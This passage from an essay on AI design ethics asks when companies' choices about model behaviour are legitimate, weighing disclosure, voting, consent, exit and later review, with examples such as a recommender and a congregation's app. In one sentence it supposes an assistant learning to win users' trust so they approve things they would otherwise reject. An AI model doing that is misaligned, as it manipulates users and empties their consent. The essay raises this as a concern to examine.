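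Both companies let businesses and individual users adjust a model's behaviour, but only within limits the companies set. A company can say in its defence that it is responsible for its product and can correct mistakes quickly. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the rules as a document that OpenAI revises as it learns from real-world use and public feedback. But OpenAI decides which feedback to act on, and any company that earns more when people use its product more has a financial interest in that decision. Dissatisfied users can switch to a competitor, though this gives them little influence if competitors have similar rules.

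### When a choice can stand without proof

People often accept decisions they think are mistaken, as when a defeated candidate concedes an election. Similarly, a design choice can be legitimate, meaning the designers were entitled to make it, even if nobody can show it was the best one. Klingefjord and colleagues describe two parts of legitimacy that political theorists distinguish. Input legitimacy requires people to believe that the right group had a say and that its views counted properly. Output legitimacy requires results that compare well with those of other procedures and look like good compromises. Both descriptions partly concern how a process appears to people, so participants who misunderstood a process could still see it as legitimate.

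Designers can reduce this danger by announcing where they have taken a side and why. If Bob's family knew that the recommender added up his ratings over a year, they would know what to object to. But few users would read such an announcement, and a company might publish reasons that had nothing to do with its decision. Independent auditors could compare the published rule with the one the recommender actually uses, but the family would still have no power to change the rule.

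That is a reason to give affected people real influence, including people who don't use the system. But a majority can treat a minority badly. A mostly secular public might vote for settings that gradually draw believers away from their faith, and a mostly religious one might do the reverse. Some limits, such as a ban on deception, should therefore hold whatever the vote. Like other process rules, these limits may favour somebody's way of life if they are precise, but even a vague ban on deception excludes some designs.

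A choice is also easier to justify to people who can easily refuse or leave the system. But Spizzirri warns that consent may lose its meaning if an assistant builds such a warm relationship with its users that they approve of things they would otherwise have rejected. An assistant could learn to do this simply because trusting users are easier to assist. The right to leave also doesn't help the brother, who never used the congregation's app but still lost his sister's company.

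Finally, designers can commit to reviewing the choice later, but by then the system may have changed the reviewers. The company could guard against this by recording what users wanted before they started, and by including people who never used the system in the review. But neither source is neutral, because non-users may not understand what the users found, and users' earlier wishes may have been ignorant. Bob's record would show that he never wanted to care about conspiracies, but a student who arrived at university content with thrillers might also have said that he never wanted to care about Beethoven.
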